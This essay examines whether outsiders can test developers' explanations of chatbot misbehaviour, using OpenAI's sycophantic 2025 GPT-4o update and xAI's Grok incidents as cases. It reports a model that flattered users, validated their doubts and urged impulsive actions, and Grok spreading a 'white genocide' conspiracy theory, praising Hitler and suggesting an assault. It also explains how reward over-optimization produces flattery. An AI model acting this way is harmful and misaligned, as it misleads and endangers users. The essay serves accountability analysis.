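# Developers' explanations of AI misbehavior that outsiders can no longer test

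## What a rollback removes and what an explanation claims

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Three days later OpenAI began a rollback, replacing the new version with an earlier one. On May 2 it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which attributed the behavior largely to changes in training. A published explanation of what caused a model's behavior is called a root-cause account.

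Nobody outside the company can run the April 25 version today, so a researcher who doubts the account cannot put the same questions to the same system, change one factor and see whether the flattery goes away. Elon Musk's company xAI also offered its own explanations for the repeated misbehavior of its chatbot, Grok, in 2025. How far outsiders should believe such explanations depends on what disappears when a company withdraws a version and on what the company is claiming when it explains the fault.

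### The parts of a deployed chatbot

Several parts work together to produce a chatbot's reply, and a fault can start in any of them.

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to an input. When a fault is in the weights, only different weights will fully remove it. During the GPT-4o episode, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin said that once a company has fine-tuned a model to be sycophantic, the sycophancy is part of the weights and switching features on or off will not undo it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). A rollback therefore replaces one set of weights with another. The company may well keep the faulty set on its servers, but outsiders can no longer query it. They can examine the weights themselves only if the developer publishes them, which OpenAI has not done for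 GPT-4o. xAI did publish the weights of Grok 2, its top model of 2024, and The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reported Musk's promise that Grok 3 would follow in about six months.

Reward signals are scores used only during training to make some responses more likely and others less likely. As OpenAI describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the company rates them according to the signals, then updates the weights to favor the higher-rated ones. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each one counts shapes the resulting model. A rollback removes the weights that a signal helped to shape, but not the signal itself, which isn't in the running system. The company has to decide separately whether to use the signal again. Outsiders see less of this part of the process than of any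 other. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores what AI developers disclose, found training data still opaque across the industry and gave OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself.

The system prompt is text that the developer places before a conversation to instruct the model. Users usually do not see it, and the developer can change it in minutes. In January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, more conversational, and its *Model Release Notes* list the update as a change to the system prompt. An edit takes the old text out of use, but copies can survive because the prompt is ordinary language that users can sometimes get a model to print. One such copy, *Grok (x.ai) prompt* (phrawzty, 2025), preserves Grok's instructions as of April 27, 2025.

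Some developers publish their prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited Anthropic and xAI with doing so and found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google or Meta. The following April, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. He may have left out xAI because it had stopped updating its public collection of Grok prompts, which in September 2026 showed no update since November 18, 2025. The published prompts can also be incomplete. Anthropic's omit the descriptions of the tools its models can use, and Willison noticed that a sentence xAI blamed for a fault in July 2025 had never appeared in xAI's published prompt history.

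User memory consists of details that a chatbot keeps from a person's earlier conversations. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Restoring an older model does not by itself erase these details, so the older model may still receive details saved while the faulty one was in use. Users can often inspect some of what a chatbot has stored about them, but not what it has stored about anyone else. Two people can therefore ask the same model the same question on the same day and get different replies without either being able to see why.

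Retrieved posts are material that the system finds on the web or a social network and feeds to the model before it answers. xAI traced one fault in Grok 4 to such material. When users asked the model for its surname, it had none, and its web search picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler", according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025). New weights would not have removed the meme from the internet, so xAI edited the prompt instead. It instructed Grok to distrust outside sources about its own identity and avoid searching for them, and later added "even when asked" (Willison, 2025). Outsiders have more evidence than usual in this case because both the posts and the prompt edits were public. They still lack the search results from any given conversation, and the same search today may well return different ones.

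The last part is the software that carries a request to a model and decides which model will answer. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had picked. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, records his statement. Repairs to this software can be just as hard to see. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 25, 2026, three days after releasing them. Anyone who tested either model on images before and after the fix tested two different systems under the same name, and the only outside traces of the change are the changelog entry and whatever replies people had saved.

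A company can change a model's weights, instructions and software at different times, so the exact combination that misbehaved can cease to exist before the rollback starts. OpenAI finished releasing its update on a Friday, edited the system prompt late on Sunday to soften the effect, and began restoring the earlier model on Monday. The original combination was available to all users for less than three days. A flattering reply that someone saved on Monday morning may have come from a slightly different system.

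### Dated snapshots and moving names

To test an old model, an outsider needs the developer to keep it running under a name that always leads to it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page calls such a version a snapshot and describes it as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model". The name gpt-4o-2024-11-20, for example, should always lead to the same model. Other names are aliases, which the company can point to a different version later. An alias doesn't necessarily lead to the newest version. On the same page, the plain name gpt-4o leads to the August 2024 snapshot, although the November one is newer. The alias chatgpt-4o-latest was meant to give programmers access to the model then in use in ChatGPT through the API, the interface by which outside software sends requests to a model. Willison (2025) thought it risky to build on, because it tended to change without warning. OpenAI does not use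 the word "snapshot" consistently, since its changelog also applies it to the newer alias chat-latest, while recording at least four changes to the model behind that alias between June and November 2026.

OpenAI lists dated GPT-4o snapshots from May, August and November 2024, but none later. When it updated the model in ChatGPT on March 27, 2025, it promised in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025) to bring the same improvements to a dated model "in the coming weeks". Wu found that no such model had appeared. So OpenAI never gave outsiders dated snapshots of the 2025 ChatGPT versions of GPT-4o, including the two they would most like to compare, the April 25 update and the version that replaced it.

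OpenAI is also withdrawing the remaining versions of GPT-4o. It retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and four days later, according to its *Deprecations*, removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API. The August and November 2024 snapshots will shut down on January 14, 2027, and OpenAI gave notice of this on October 14, 2026. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through the sales team after a shutdown date. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, with an exception for safety and compliance. The April 2025 rollback, by contrast, was finished within about two days of the first system-prompt edit.

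Requests to a dated model name may still go to a different model. On May 15, 2026, xAI retired Grok 3 and the version of Grok 4 called grok-4-0709 from its API. xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* explains that requests to the old names now go to Grok 4.3 so that customers need not change their code. A researcher who reruns a 2025 test under one of those names without having read the notice will get answers from Grok 4.3 instead of the original model. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)* sets August 15, 2026 as the end of access to Grok 4 for Oracle's own cloud customers.

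*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, November 2026) gives a sense of how common this loss is. The study matched the models in 74,029 language-processing papers published since 2018 to the developers' retirement records. Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% relied on at least one version that the developer had since deprecated. That figure overstates the loss, because a deprecated model still runs until its shutdown date. By June 2026, 34.3% of the papers had at least one model that was already shut down, and in 1,348 papers every closed model from these developers had been shut down.

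More important for investigating an incident, only 14% of the mentions of closed models in these papers specified an exact snapshot, even though the researchers were writing for publication and had every reason to be careful. Ordinary users who screenshot an alarming reply are unlikely to do better, and in April 2025 ChatGPT gave them no dated snapshot name to record.

Even a snapshot would preserve only part of a faulty version, because programmers who call a model through the API write their own instructions and do not get ChatGPT's system prompt or a user's stored memory.

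### Five claims inside one account

A root-cause explanation usually reads as a single story but contains up to five separate claims. Evidence that settles one claim may be irrelevant to another.

| Claim | What the company asserts | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | What the system did | Saved replies and logs from many users |
| Change | Which component differed from before | Old and new prompts, release notes, version records |
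| Mechanism | How the change produced the behavior | Experiments that alter one component and hold the rest still |
| Authorization | Who decided on the change or approved it | Internal messages, approval records, staff testimony |
| Remedy | Whether the fix ended the behavior | The same questions, asked many times before and after |

Losing the faulty version does most harm to claims about mechanism, because testing them directly requires running that version with one thing changed. Claims about what the model did hold up better, because users keep records of what they saw. Claims about authorization are about people. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote in a post that Willison reproduced that an employee had changed Grok's prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". No experiment on Grok could have confirmed or refuted that, even with access to every weight and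 prompt.

A developer's explanation can be right on one claim and wrong on another. Suppose a travel company's chatbot starts promising refunds that the company does not give. The company announces that an employee, acting alone, added the line "keep every customer happy" to the system prompt, that this line caused the promises, and that deleting it stopped them. Customers' screenshots confirm the promises, and a leaked copy of the prompt contains the line. But the earliest screenshot is two days older than the line. The real cause was an outdated refund policy that the chatbot's search tool had begun to pick up, and a technician happened to take that page down the same evening the company deleted the line. The company was right about the chatbot's conduct and the change to the prompt, but wrong about the mechanism. Its remedy seemed to work only because the technician had removed the outdated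 page. Whether the employee acted alone remains unknown.

A rollback reverses every change in an update at once. OpenAI's April 25 update combined several changes, including to the handling of user feedback, memory and fresher data. If the flattery subsided after OpenAI restored the earlier version, that is good evidence that something in the update caused it, but it doesn't show which change was responsible.

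## Why some provisionally believe OpenAI's account of GPT-4o

Only OpenAI could investigate which of the April changes had made ChatGPT so flattering, and it published two explanations within eight days of the release. Several people who know this kind of training well found the longer one believable. They believe it provisionally, using it as their working explanation but ready to give it up if better evidence appears.

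### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI's release notes described "subtle changes to the way it responds" that would make the model more proactive. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". The update was available only in ChatGPT and not yet through the API, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). OpenAI published no new benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify.

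Complaints spread quickly. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, the journalist Sharon Goldman (2025) described asking for feedback on an outline and being praised for "great instincts" and "absolutely pivotal" material. OpenAI had been monitoring usage and user feedback since the release, and by Sunday, April 27, it saw that the model was not behaving as intended. It edited the system prompt late that night and began the rollback on Monday, spreading it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

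In a post on X quoted by Fortune, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", but both of OpenAI's later explanations cover only the most recent update. If the update before it had already made the model more flattering, then whatever was new in April can explain only the additional flattery, and the version OpenAI restored was part of the problem too. OpenAI's phrase "noticeably more sycophantic" is consistent with this.

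### Two explanations, three days apart

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on the night of April 29, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This diagnoses the company's priorities more than the model, since OpenAI did not specify what it had changed in training. Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin".

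The May 2 post was much more specific. OpenAI said that each update bundles many small adjustments, which staff test separately and then combine in a single model. Its explanation of the April 25 update has five steps, and OpenAI was more confident about some than others.

| Step in the explanation | How firmly OpenAI put it | What outsiders would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The update combined changes to user feedback, memory, fresher data and other things | As fact | A full list of the changes |
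| One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | As fact | How much that signal counted toward the total score |
| The changes had each looked beneficial, but in combination they tipped the model toward sycophancy | "early assessment", "may have" | Models trained with one change left out |
| Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy | "we believe" | How much the main signal counted before and after |
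| Users' ratings favored agreeable replies and so enlarged the shift | "can sometimes", "likely" | The ratings, with the replies they were for |

OpenAI stated firmly what it had changed, and said its best guess so far was that those changes had produced the flattery. Of the five claims a root-cause account can contain, these are the change and the mechanism.

OpenAI published nothing from the right-hand column and did not release the weights of either version. The most useful missing item is an ablation, an experiment in which researchers retrain a model without one ingredient to see whether the fault persists. If OpenAI had run any ablations by May 2, it did not report them. It also gave no sycophancy score for the faulty version or the one it restored, so readers had no measure of how much worse the April update was.

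The two posts also seem inconsistent on one point. In April, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as something it already used to teach its models how to behave. In May, it said this update added a reward signal based on that feedback. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI's statements can both be true, since it might have used the ratings earlier to choose example replies for the model to imitate, without scoring new replies with them. But if a similar reward shaped earlier versions without causing this much flattery, the added signal is less likely to explain the problem, and the other changes or the weight OpenAI gave the signal this time are more likely to.

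### An invented example of mixed rewards

A small calculation makes OpenAI's mechanism easier to follow. All the numbers here are invented, since OpenAI published none.

A user shows the model a weak business plan, and during training the model writes two replies, one candid about the plan's problems and one flattering. The main reward signal, which represents qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The user-feedback signal, which predicts whether people will click thumbs-up, gives the candid reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. The training software weights the two scores and adds them.

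Let *f* be the share of the total that comes from user feedback. The main reward then has the remaining share, 1 − *f*.

- Candid reply: 0.8(1 − *f*) + 0.4*f* = 0.8 − 0.4*f*
- Flattering reply: 0.5(1 − *f*) + 0.9*f* = 0.5 + 0.4*f*

The totals are equal when 0.3 = 0.8*f*, or *f* = 0.375. If user feedback supplies less than 37.5% of the total, the candid reply scores higher and training makes candor more likely; above that share, training makes flattery more likely. Because training repeats this over many prompts and replies, even a small advantage can greatly change the finished model.

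The example can also show how several harmless-looking changes might do damage in combination. Suppose the update also adds a signal that rewards replies for drawing on what the model remembers about the user, and that this signal scores the two replies exactly as user feedback does. (OpenAI did not describe its memory change as a reward signal, so this part is invented too.) With user feedback alone at 25% of the total, the candid reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60. With the memory signal alone at 20%, it wins by 0.72 to 0.58. A company that tested the two changes separately would therefore have seen no problem with either. With both in the same model, they make up 45% of the total, and the flattering reply wins by 0.68 to 0.62.

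Weakening the main reward is not enough, though, unless another reward favors the flattering reply. If user feedback had scored both replies 0.6, increasing its weight would have shrunk the candid reply's lead but never reversed it. OpenAI's explanation therefore depends on its last step, that users' ratings favored agreeable replies, which OpenAI hedged with "can sometimes" and "likely".

The arithmetic shows that OpenAI's account is coherent, which is a fairly weak test. If user feedback had made up 30% of the total, the same invented scores would have produced a more candid model. Without the real shares and scores, an outsider cannot tell whether the scoring behind the April update favored a more or less candid model.

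### Reasons to accept the account for now

One reason to believe OpenAI is that nobody else is in a better position to know. The company had both versions of the model, the training records, the users' ratings and the results of its tests. Anyone who rejects its explanation needs another, and those that outsiders could offer in May 2025 rested on much less evidence. Goldman reported that a hacker had extracted ChatGPT's system prompts from before and after the rollback and thought the wording might have contributed, but OpenAI had changed the model's weights as well as its prompt. OpenAI's exclusive access is a reason to listen to the company, but trusting it requires other reasons, because the same access means it could have shaded its explanation without much risk that anyone would notice.

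Some reasons to provisionally believe OpenAI's account come from earlier research. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Nathan Lambert (2025), who writes and teaches about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of training methods that turns people's judgments of replies into rewards, stressed that sycophancy was not a new problem. He quoted John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left the company, as saying that a probable cause of sycophancy is having the same person write the prompt and judge the answer. Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT have this property because users rate replies to their own prompts, including replies that praise their own plans or poems.

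Lambert placed the incident in a wider category called over-optimization, in which a model keeps improving on the score used in training while the quality that score was supposed to represent gets worse. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a later course on RLHF, illustrates this with a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then trained a language model to score well with the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose for a while and then fell. Anyone watching only the smaller models' scores would have thought the training was going well, which resembles what OpenAI reported about its own tests.

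Later research supports the general idea but complicates the simple version, in which users just reward flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the behavior to the preferences themselves, whereas Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that the replies people preferred in three large datasets were only modestly more agreeable than the alternatives. The mechanism's familiarity makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but its researchers would have thought of a familiar mechanism first, whether or not they had confirmed it, so the explanation would sound plausible even if it were mistaken.

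Lambert accepted the account and added to it. He called the failure "partially bog-standard over-optimization" and partly the result of OpenAI's decision to train directly on user data "without sufficient controls in place". He inferred that OpenAI had built a separate reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this model had probably been too easy to exploit. In the lecture he called OpenAI's post "unusually candid" but retold its account with fewer qualifications. He said the user-feedback signal "overpowered the primary rewards", while OpenAI had written only that it believed several changes together had weakened its main signal. He did label as "my intuition" his explanation that this happened because reinforcement learning optimizes whatever objective is easiest to improve. Students who learn about the incident from the lecture will still get a simpler and more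 certain explanation than OpenAI gave in May 2025. Lambert's agreement is some evidence that the mechanism is plausible, since he is an expert, but he had no access to the training run and so could not independently confirm what went wrong.

Willison criticized OpenAI's first post but was "delighted" with the second, which reminded him of "a good outage postmortem", the report engineers write after a service breaks down. He valued its detailed description of how OpenAI builds and tests its updates. He was more careful about the cause, writing that memory looked as if it might be involved, "though not definitively the cause". He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its automated tests and user trials over its "vibe checks", informal sessions in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it behaves.

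The post's most damaging admissions also concern those vibe checks. Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI conceded that releasing the update anyway because of the positive signals from users "was the wrong call". It also conceded that none of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, even though the company had been discussing the risk for some time and its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

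OpenAI did not have to disclose any of this, since outsiders could not have learned it from the model's replies. Former employees who had been critical of the company gave it credit. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who respected the company's decision to say plainly that it had run no sycophancy tests. Ryan Lowe, another former employee, was glad that OpenAI had shared more, though he thought it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all. Mowshowitz himself thought OpenAI had given good information about its decision to release the update but much less about how the sycophancy got into the model.

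In the May 2 post, OpenAI also made promises, some of which outsiders could check. It said it would announce even subtle updates and include their known limitations. Its record before then was poor. In August 2024, it had described a GPT-4o update as "bug fixes and performance improvements" and explained that it did not yet know how to describe the differences in detail. In the weeks after the post, OpenAI disclosed more in its release notes. It recorded a small edit to GPT-4o's instructions on May 12 and, on June 6, the withdrawal of a week-old version of another model, o4-mini, with the reason for it. The notes for a voice update the next day listed its known faults, including unexpected variations in tone and pitch.

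This is modest evidence of good faith, but it has no direct bearing on what caused the flattery. Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, although it had just named that reward as a likely contributor. OpenAI had called the signal "often useful", so it may have intended to keep it but give it less weight. If OpenAI had committed to removing it and the model had then become less flattering, outsiders would have had at least a rough test of the explanation.

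### Whether OpenAI meant to do it

Lambert reported that a surprising number of well-respected people in the AI community thought OpenAI had made the change intentionally and reversed it only because of the reaction. A possible motive is that people may come back more often to a chatbot that admires them. A similar view now appears in lawsuits against OpenAI, which the attorneys general of eight US states announced on October 14, 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the complaints cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and increase engagement. These are allegations, and the suits cover much more than the April update.

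Lambert thought people were attributing to malice what was "a simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error". He thought OpenAI's culture favored giving users something of value over maximizing the time they spend, and extra use costs the company money. He had talked to people who train model behavior at several leading laboratories, and wrote that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar" and that they were busier with problems such as making a model permissive enough, but not too permissive, on sensitive topics. He also suggested that laboratory staff might overlook problems ordinary users run into, because many staff use carefully written prompts or different versions of the model. Adler had likewise seen the incident as a failure of control. The day before the rollback, he told Goldman it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals were so different from the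 ones the company wanted it to have.

Lambert's reply is persuasive about the people who do the training, but less so about the people who decide what to release. OpenAI wrote that its A/B tests measure usage patterns as well as ratings. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later reported, citing employees, that test users had been more likely to return daily to the version the company chose. So somebody at OpenAI was looking at retention. The speed of the rollback is weak evidence either way, because the company would have had good reason to reverse course that weekend whether it had made an honest mistake or misjudged how much flattery its users would tolerate.

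The word "deliberate" also covers two accusations. One is that OpenAI set out to make a flattering model. The other is that it released a model its users liked despite warnings from its own staff, without wanting flattery for its own sake. OpenAI's admissions strongly support the second accusation but give no real support to the first. Of the five claims, they are most relevant to authorization, because they cover what the company knew when it approved the update and why it went ahead. They also support the claim about conduct, since OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

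The admissions give much less support to OpenAI's claim about the mechanism. The lack of a sycophancy test explains why OpenAI failed to notice the flattery before release, but not why the model flattered people. Knowing the company's intent would not settle the mechanism either, because a reward based on thumbs-up clicks would push a model in the same direction whatever OpenAI had hoped to get from it. Someone can therefore accept the technical explanation in full while suspecting OpenAI of chasing engagement, or question whether it identified the right cause while being sure that it made an honest mistake.

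## Why others distrust xAI's accounts of Grok

When OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update, it admitted that it had been wrong to release it. xAI explained three incidents between February and July 2025, and each time it blamed someone or something other than its leadership or its model. Many outsiders found this increasingly hard to believe.

Grok's owner, Elon Musk, is also part of the reason. People can chat with Grok privately or tag @grok under a post on X, the social network that xAI owns, to get a public reply. Musk often posts there about politics. When Grok's behavior protected his reputation or echoed his opinions, people suspected that he was involved.

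### Three incidents in five months

In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found, in the reasoning it displayed, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the line without consulting anyone, thinking it would help. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes another post in which he described this person as a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said Musk "was not involved at any point". Babuschkin did not say when the employee had added the line, and Nolan reported only that the block was brief. xAI deleted the line after users pointed it out. Babuschkin thought the system was "working as it should", since users had been able to see the prompt and complain.

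The May incident was much more noticeable. On May 14, people who tagged Grok under posts about a baseball player's salary or HBO's new name got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that white farmers there are being killed in an organized campaign. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the replies continued for several hours and that somebody then deleted many of them.

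xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and then posted an explanation late on Thursday, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduced in full. At about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, Pacific time, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. In doing so they had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to let the public comment on every change. It also promised new checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It did not say when it had removed the edit.

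Around the same time, Grok told a user that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) dated this reply to May 15 and suggested that it might have been a side effect of the edit, which reportedly instructed Grok to doubt mainstream narratives. As of May 19, xAI had not confirmed or denied this. The official prompt is another possible cause. According to Newsday (2025), the version that xAI put on GitHub that Thursday instructed Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media".

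Musk wrote on July 4 that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over that weekend the company added a line to Grok's published prompt instructing it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 8, Grok publicly praised Adolf Hitler, linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism and called itself "MechaHitler". Jewish Insider reported that Grok also suggested ways to break into one X user's house and sexually assault him, in response to that user.

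xAI suspended the replies that evening and published its explanation late on July 11. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, xAI had updated "an upstream code path", and the update had stayed live for 16 hours. It had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. xAI blamed three lines in particular, which told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human". These had led Grok to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. The company said it had removed the old code and reorganized the whole system "to prevent further abuse", and it published the new prompt. It also wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in the text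 given by *xAI apologizes for Grok's 'horrific behavior'*.

In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, repeated this explanation in a letter to members of Congress and made it more definite. According to Jewish Insider, which obtained the letter, Lim called the episode "a bug, plain and simple", and said it had involved no changes to the model's parameters (its weights), training data or fine-tuning. She also said xAI had added new tests before release.

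### What changed and who allowed it

In each of these accounts, xAI says what changed technically and who was responsible. It published much less to support its claims about responsibility.

| Incident | What changed, according to xAI | Who was responsible, according to xAI | What xAI made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | One line in the system prompt | An employee who asked nobody, and not Musk | The prompt, which users could already read |
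| May | An edit to the system prompt | Somebody who got around the review process | The prompts in use afterward, but not the edit |
| July | Old instructions, brought back by a code update | Nobody intended it | Three of the old lines and the new prompt |

Outsiders could check the technical claim in May fairly well because many of them saw the behavior as it happened. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about white genocide. She told Newsday that chatbots' answers normally vary, but Grok's made nearly identical points whatever the question, and she concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response. CNBC and Gizmodo independently confirmed the pattern, according to The Decoder. Platformer reported that two computer scientists who spoke to 404 Media suspected the system prompt,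 because editing it is the quickest way to change a bot's output if one doesn't care what else the edit disrupts. The behavior also started and stopped within a day, which fits a prompt edit much better than a newly trained model.

None of this evidence could identify who made the edit or who had agreed to it. An engineer with strong views about South Africa could have edited the prompt and told nobody. The engineer could instead have seen Grok contradict Musk and hoped to please him, or an executive could have asked for Grok's answers to be "fixed" and the engineer skipped the review to save time. The edit could be word for word the same in all of these cases, and Grok's replies would then look the same too. In each case, xAI could also have written truthfully that somebody had circumvented its review process. xAI did not explain who is allowed to approve a change, so outsiders cannot tell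 whether the executive's request would have made this one "authorized".

Records that could help distinguish these cases would normally exist. Software teams keep logs of who changed which line and when, and xAI must have had some such record, since it gave the time of the edit to within minutes. Approval requests and messages sent around that time would reveal more. VentureBeat observed that xAI gave no names and no technical details of the change or how it got past review. Not naming an employee is reasonable, since they might face harassment. But xAI could have published the edit and a log with the name blacked out.

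News reports made the company's claim sound more definite than it was. Many said that xAI had blamed an employee, and some said a "rogue" one. xAI's statement implied this by promising to stop employees from making unreviewed edits, but it did not explicitly say that an employee had made this one. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* pointed out the omission and raised the possibility that the wording could include the company's owner. VentureBeat quoted a reply in which Grok itself used the phrase "rogue employee". When a journalist asked whether the employee was Musk, Grok answered that it highly doubted it. These replies are not evidence of who made the edit, since a chatbot has no access to its maker's personnel files and will readily produce a plausible story.

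In July, xAI made a more detailed technical claim, saying it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible. An ablation here would mean deleting a line from the instructions and asking the same questions again, which takes far less computation than retraining a model. This was a stronger claim about method than OpenAI had made in May, but xAI gave no results, and at least one of the lines it blamed had never appeared in the prompts it published.

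Some outside evidence supports xAI's claim that the problem lay in the software around the model. Mowshowitz wrote in *No, Grok, No* (2025) that by all reports the private version of Grok had behaved normally while the public bot was praising Hitler. If both used the same weights, the difference must have come from something else. But "independent of the model" can mean that the model did not change, or that it did not contribute to the problem. The private version's normal behavior is evidence only for the first. A model trained on a lot of extremist material might behave normally until an instruction brings that material out. House members raised this possibility in July when they asked Musk why a reasonable observer should not conclude that the posts reflected patterns "embedded in its training data and model weights". Lim's letter said that nobody had altered the weights, which doesn't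 address whether the weights contributed to the posts.

### Why critics stopped giving xAI the benefit of the doubt

Renée DiResta, who studies propaganda, was already doubtful in May. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* (DiResta, 2025), she pointed out that this was the second time xAI had attributed a politically convenient change to somebody acting alone, and that it was still unclear who had made it. She contrasted this with Google's response in 2024, when its Gemini image generator produced Black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazi soldiers. The executive in charge paused the feature, explained what went wrong and apologized. Musk condemned Google's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming" at the time, but when DiResta wrote, he had not directly acknowledged Grok's fixation.

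After the July incident, Mowshowitz wrote that "three (escalating) times is enemy action", and that people should consider xAI's track record when deciding whether to trust the company or Grok. xAI presented each incident as an exception. One unapproved edit by a new employee is easy to believe, but it is harder to believe that somebody then got around a review process less than three months later, and that old instructions came back by accident less than two months after that. Yet xAI still called July an isolated incident, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

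Both changes that xAI attributed to individuals also favored Musk. The February instruction protected Musk and Donald Trump, whom he was then advising. The May edit promoted a subject that Musk often raised. Gizmodo reported that Musk had shared a post claiming that a row of white crosses marked murdered white farmers. When users asked Grok about it, Grok answered that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. The strange replies began the next day. Gizmodo acknowledged that it had no proof of Musk's involvement and that staff might have acted on their own to take his side. But it recalled a 2023 report that Musk had demanded changes to the algorithm of Twitter, which he had recently bought, because he was upset that a Super Bowl post by President Biden had attracted more views than his own.

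xAI had a clear interest in explanations that protected its model and its leaders. If the weights had caused the July posts, every product that used them would have been suspect. Musk presented a new model, Grok 4, on July 9, the day after the posts, and within days the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract to use a version of Grok. A separate group of House Democrats immediately asked whether Musk could alter that version's answers. An outdated piece of code in a social media bot was about the least damaging cause that xAI could have found. OpenAI had similar interests when it explained GPT-4o, of course, but it volunteered that it had overruled its own testers. The nearest equivalent from xAI was its admission in May that somebody had been able to bypass its review process.

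xAI's explanation of July also differed from one that Musk had given two days earlier. On July 9 he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This blamed the model's temperament and the people who had exploited it, whereas xAI's later account blamed old instructions. The two can be partly reconciled, because instructions to match a user's tone could make a bot easier to manipulate. But Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references had appeared without any prompting. The historian Angus Johnston called Musk's and xAI's explanations "easily falsified", in an account carried by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. Musk's version also fits poorly with the claim that the model was not at fault, since eagerness to please is usually a product of training.

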